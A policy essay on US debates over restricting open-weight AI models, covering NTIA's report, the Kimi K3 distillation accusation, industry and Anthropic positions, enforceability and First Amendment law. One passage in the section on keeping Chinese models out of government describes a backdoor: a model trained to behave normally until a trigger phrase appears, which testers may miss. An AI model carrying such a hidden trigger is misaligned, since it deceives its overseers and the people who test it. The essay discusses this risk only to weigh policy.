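NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) draws on 332 public comments and compares three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have made the evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers need the weights to study a model's dangers. NTIA proposed that officials choose warning signs for each risk and decide in advance which results would make them consider a restriction.

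NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Under this plan, officials can use that time to test the closed model and, if necessary, restrict open ones before any of them has the ability. Once an open-weight model has it, removing the ability from circulation may be impossible.

The British AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate leaves four to seven months to test and regulate a new hacking ability. If testers needed two months to establish that the ability was dangerous, officials would have two to five months to adopt a rule and bring it into force. The US Commerce Department gave companies four months just to prepare for most of its 2025 export rule.

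NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also warned that evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the report in January 2025, but the Commerce Department has continued to test Chinese open-weight models.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of distillation

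In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot acknowledges that K3 has not matched the best closed models overall (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026).

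American officials were already worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On April 23, the White House had alleged that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that K3 learned from Anthropic's Mythos model.

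If the accusation is true, Moonshot did not need to steal anyone's weights. A company can keep its weights secure and still lose some of their value through the answers it sells. Closed-model developers can respond by verifying customers' identities and looking for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic requests.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. Around July 20, news reports suggested the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

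### What a limit could mean

People in this dispute often speak of a "ban", but the proposals differ in who would have to comply:

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or ban for publishing models above a level of capability | Developers under US jurisdiction | The release of a dangerous American model | Releases in China and elsewhere |
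| Sanctions, or a ban on business use of Chinese models | American companies | Dependence on Chinese developers | Criminals and users abroad |
| Ban on Chinese models in government | Agencies and their contractors | Hidden flaws in official systems | Everyone else |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Cloud and hosting companies | Easy access to the largest models | Small models on private computers, and hosts abroad |
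| Tighter limits on chips and cloud computing | Chip sellers and cloud companies | Some future Chinese models | Weights already published |

NTIA also describes milder limits on publication. One rule would require developers to release models in stages, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests. Another would let the public use a model only through a hosted service.

According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence. The effect on open weights is less certain, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, and downloading a model from Moonshot does not involve sending the company anything. Many companies would probably still stay away from a listed developer's models to avoid legal trouble.

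### The case for limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the safety case for limits in detail, although he opposes a blanket ban on open weights. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks dangerous ones, wherever they come from, may be riskier than closed models.

Amodei worries most about biology. A capable enough model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model would not help the defenders enough, because the hard part of defence is making and distributing vaccines rather than getting advice.

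He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all but the less capable models, whether open or closed. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model might add filters and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model could have to keep the weights private, so the same test could restrict open release much more.

A ban on business use of Chinese models would do little about these dangers. Anthropic's statement points out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army. Amodei would rather restrict sales of powerful chips to China and stop industrial-scale distillation.

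The argument for keeping Chinese models out of government is stronger. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and testers might never find that phrase. This risk justifies caution about using the models in weapons systems, but it is a weak reason to stop a bakery from writing advertisements with Qwen.

Some supporters of regulation oppose both banning open models and exempting them from safety duties. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Such a requirement would extend the American testing framework to open models, which it now excludes.

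Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models and could leave the state to provide AI as public infrastructure, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Even if he is right about investment, slower progress would give governments more time to prepare, so his economic argument does not support the safety case for limiting open weights.

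### The industry letter and its critics

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

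The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a small firm adapt an advanced model without training its own, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that publishing weights carries risks, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

Anthropic agrees with the letter on access, competition and customer control, but does not agree that openness necessarily favours defenders. The letter may be right about hacking, and Anthropic about new viruses. A company that uses an open model to find a security flaw can sometimes fix it the same day, but a health service that learns of a new virus cannot protect a population that quickly.

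The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means a harm must happen first, the restriction would come after the point at which NTIA thought it could be most effective. If a dangerous test result is enough, the signatories are much closer to Amodei's position than the public dispute suggests.

Commercial interests help explain the positions, though they don't show who is right. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. In an interview three days before the letter, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, urged Washington not to ban Chinese open models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). He later wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

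American restrictions could also help Chinese developers. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models. This is a good argument against a ban that applies only to American developers, but a weaker one against a short delay for testing.

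In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It says companies in many sectors benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect a country's control over the technology it relies on (digital sovereignty).

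A ban on publishing would be easiest to enforce against large American developers, because the government knows who they are and they have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Officials would still need to define which models are too capable to publish. NTIA notes that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, so a limit based on size soon becomes outdated. Direct tests of dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but they take longer and developers can dispute the results.

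To ban Chinese models, lawmakers would have to decide which models count as Chinese. If an American company fine-tunes and renames Kimi K3, nearly all of the model's abilities still come from Moonshot. A ban that covered such derivatives would apply to many American products, since most of the large American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. If lawmakers exempted derivatives, companies could easily evade the ban with a small amount of fine-tuning.

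Removing published copies would be harder still. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another. No central site holds the file, so authorities cannot stop its distribution by ordering one company to remove it.

For the largest models, a data centre is a plausible example of the "chokepoints" at which Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication. Even if someone rounded K3's weights to four bits each, or half a byte, they would take up:

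(2.8 × 10¹²) × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

With each weight rounded to 4 bits, K3 would need at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Most people who want to use K3 therefore need a hosting company, which a government can find and regulate. The same rounding would shrink Qwen3.8-27B to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop, so a hosting rule would not stop someone from running it at home.

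The United States can regulate many of the hosts. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the chips and cloud services that give the United States its advantage also help Chinese models spread. The US government could require American hosts to check customers, watch for misuse or refuse certain models. Monitoring would interfere less with lawful use than refusing to host a model, and it would also address misuse of American models. If American hosts had to drop K3, customers could move to a foreign host that kept no logs.

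Requiring developers to check everyone who downloads their weights would be less practical. Another article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to make these checks, which would destroy the core of open access. The controls would also do little about misuse within the United States.

Training a model takes many chips, so tighter controls on chips could slow Chinese developers' work on future models. But the controls could also encourage open release, because a shortage of chips is already one reason these companies let others host their models.

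China could also restrict open release. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 as a sign of a potential shift in policy and considers what such restrictions would mean for AI sovereignty. If China and the United States both restricted their strongest open models, a country such as Kenya might have to choose between older weights and a foreign company's hosted service. The restrictions might reduce the risk of misuse, but the foreign company or its government could cut off the service.

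### Bernstein, Junger and the publication of code

A law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. The closest precedents are two cases about encryption.

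In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him 2–1. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the readable text of a program, to explain ideas to each other. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not allow proper court review.

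The judges stressed that they were not ruling on all software. Their decision also lost its force as a precedent when the court agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course, and he challenged the export rules that restricted this. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that courts must consider what the code does, and that national security can justify restrictions. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

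Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody writes them by hand or can learn an idea by reading the file. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it. The government could make the same argument about weights that help people build weapons. The arguments for treating weights as speech are that scientists publish them so others can check and extend their work, and that a model reflects its developer's choices about what to teach it.

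Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. These protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must promptly either permit a film or go to court, where the censor bears the burden of proof. For AI, this could mean a published list of dangerous abilities and a deadline of perhaps 30 days, after which the developer could release the weights unless the government had gone to court.

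Such protections create a safety risk. If the tests are difficult, the deadline may pass before officials know enough to persuade a judge, and the developer can then publish the weights, which can't be undone. A court could reduce this risk by ordering a short delay when early results are alarming.

### Rules on outputs and Chinese models

Rules on outputs raise a different constitutional problem because they often govern what a model may say. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source and that AI companies have a right to make editorial choices. In a press release from his organisation, TechFreedom, he says that measures such as a ban on AI companions for minors restrict content. Courts generally uphold such restrictions only if the government has a compelling reason and the law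 goes no further than necessary.

A rule on conduct is easier to defend than a licence requirement for releasing weights. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and a law against fraud applies whether the criminal or a model writes the fraudulent emails. That law punishes people only after they have done something wrong, but a licence requirement could stop a developer who may have harmed nobody. The requirement could be neutral about ideas, since it would test a model's capabilities, but courts are especially suspicious of rules that block publication in advance.

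The right to receive information could also protect Americans who want to use Chinese models. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to submit a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because the app collected so much data about Americans. That reasoning applies better to a chatbot hosted in China than to downloaded weights, which do not send data to their developer on their own.

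Sanctions would face another obstacle because the main US sanctions statute does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. If courts counted weights as information, the Treasury could stop payments to Moonshot but perhaps not downloads of K3.

### What Washington has done

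The federal government does not appear to have restricted the publication of weights or private companies' use of them. The 2025 export rule exempted published weights, the June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned hosted models, and the testing framework is officially voluntary. After the July threats, the administration does not seem to have sanctioned Moonshot or banned its models.

The US government has done more about computing power. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to a summary by CNAS. The rule presumably concerns advanced chips that these companies rent in data centres rather than import. It could affect how strong the next Chinese models are, but not who may download the current ones.

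In December 2025 Congress passed a defence policy act that requires the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. Members have also proposed banning Chinese models throughout the federal government, and in January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Neither proposal appears to have become law. The Senate negotiators' draft that would let the government block unsafe models could apply to open-weight models, but it is still a draft. For now, an American company can apparently download K3, modify it and offer it to private customers, subject to Moonshot's licence.
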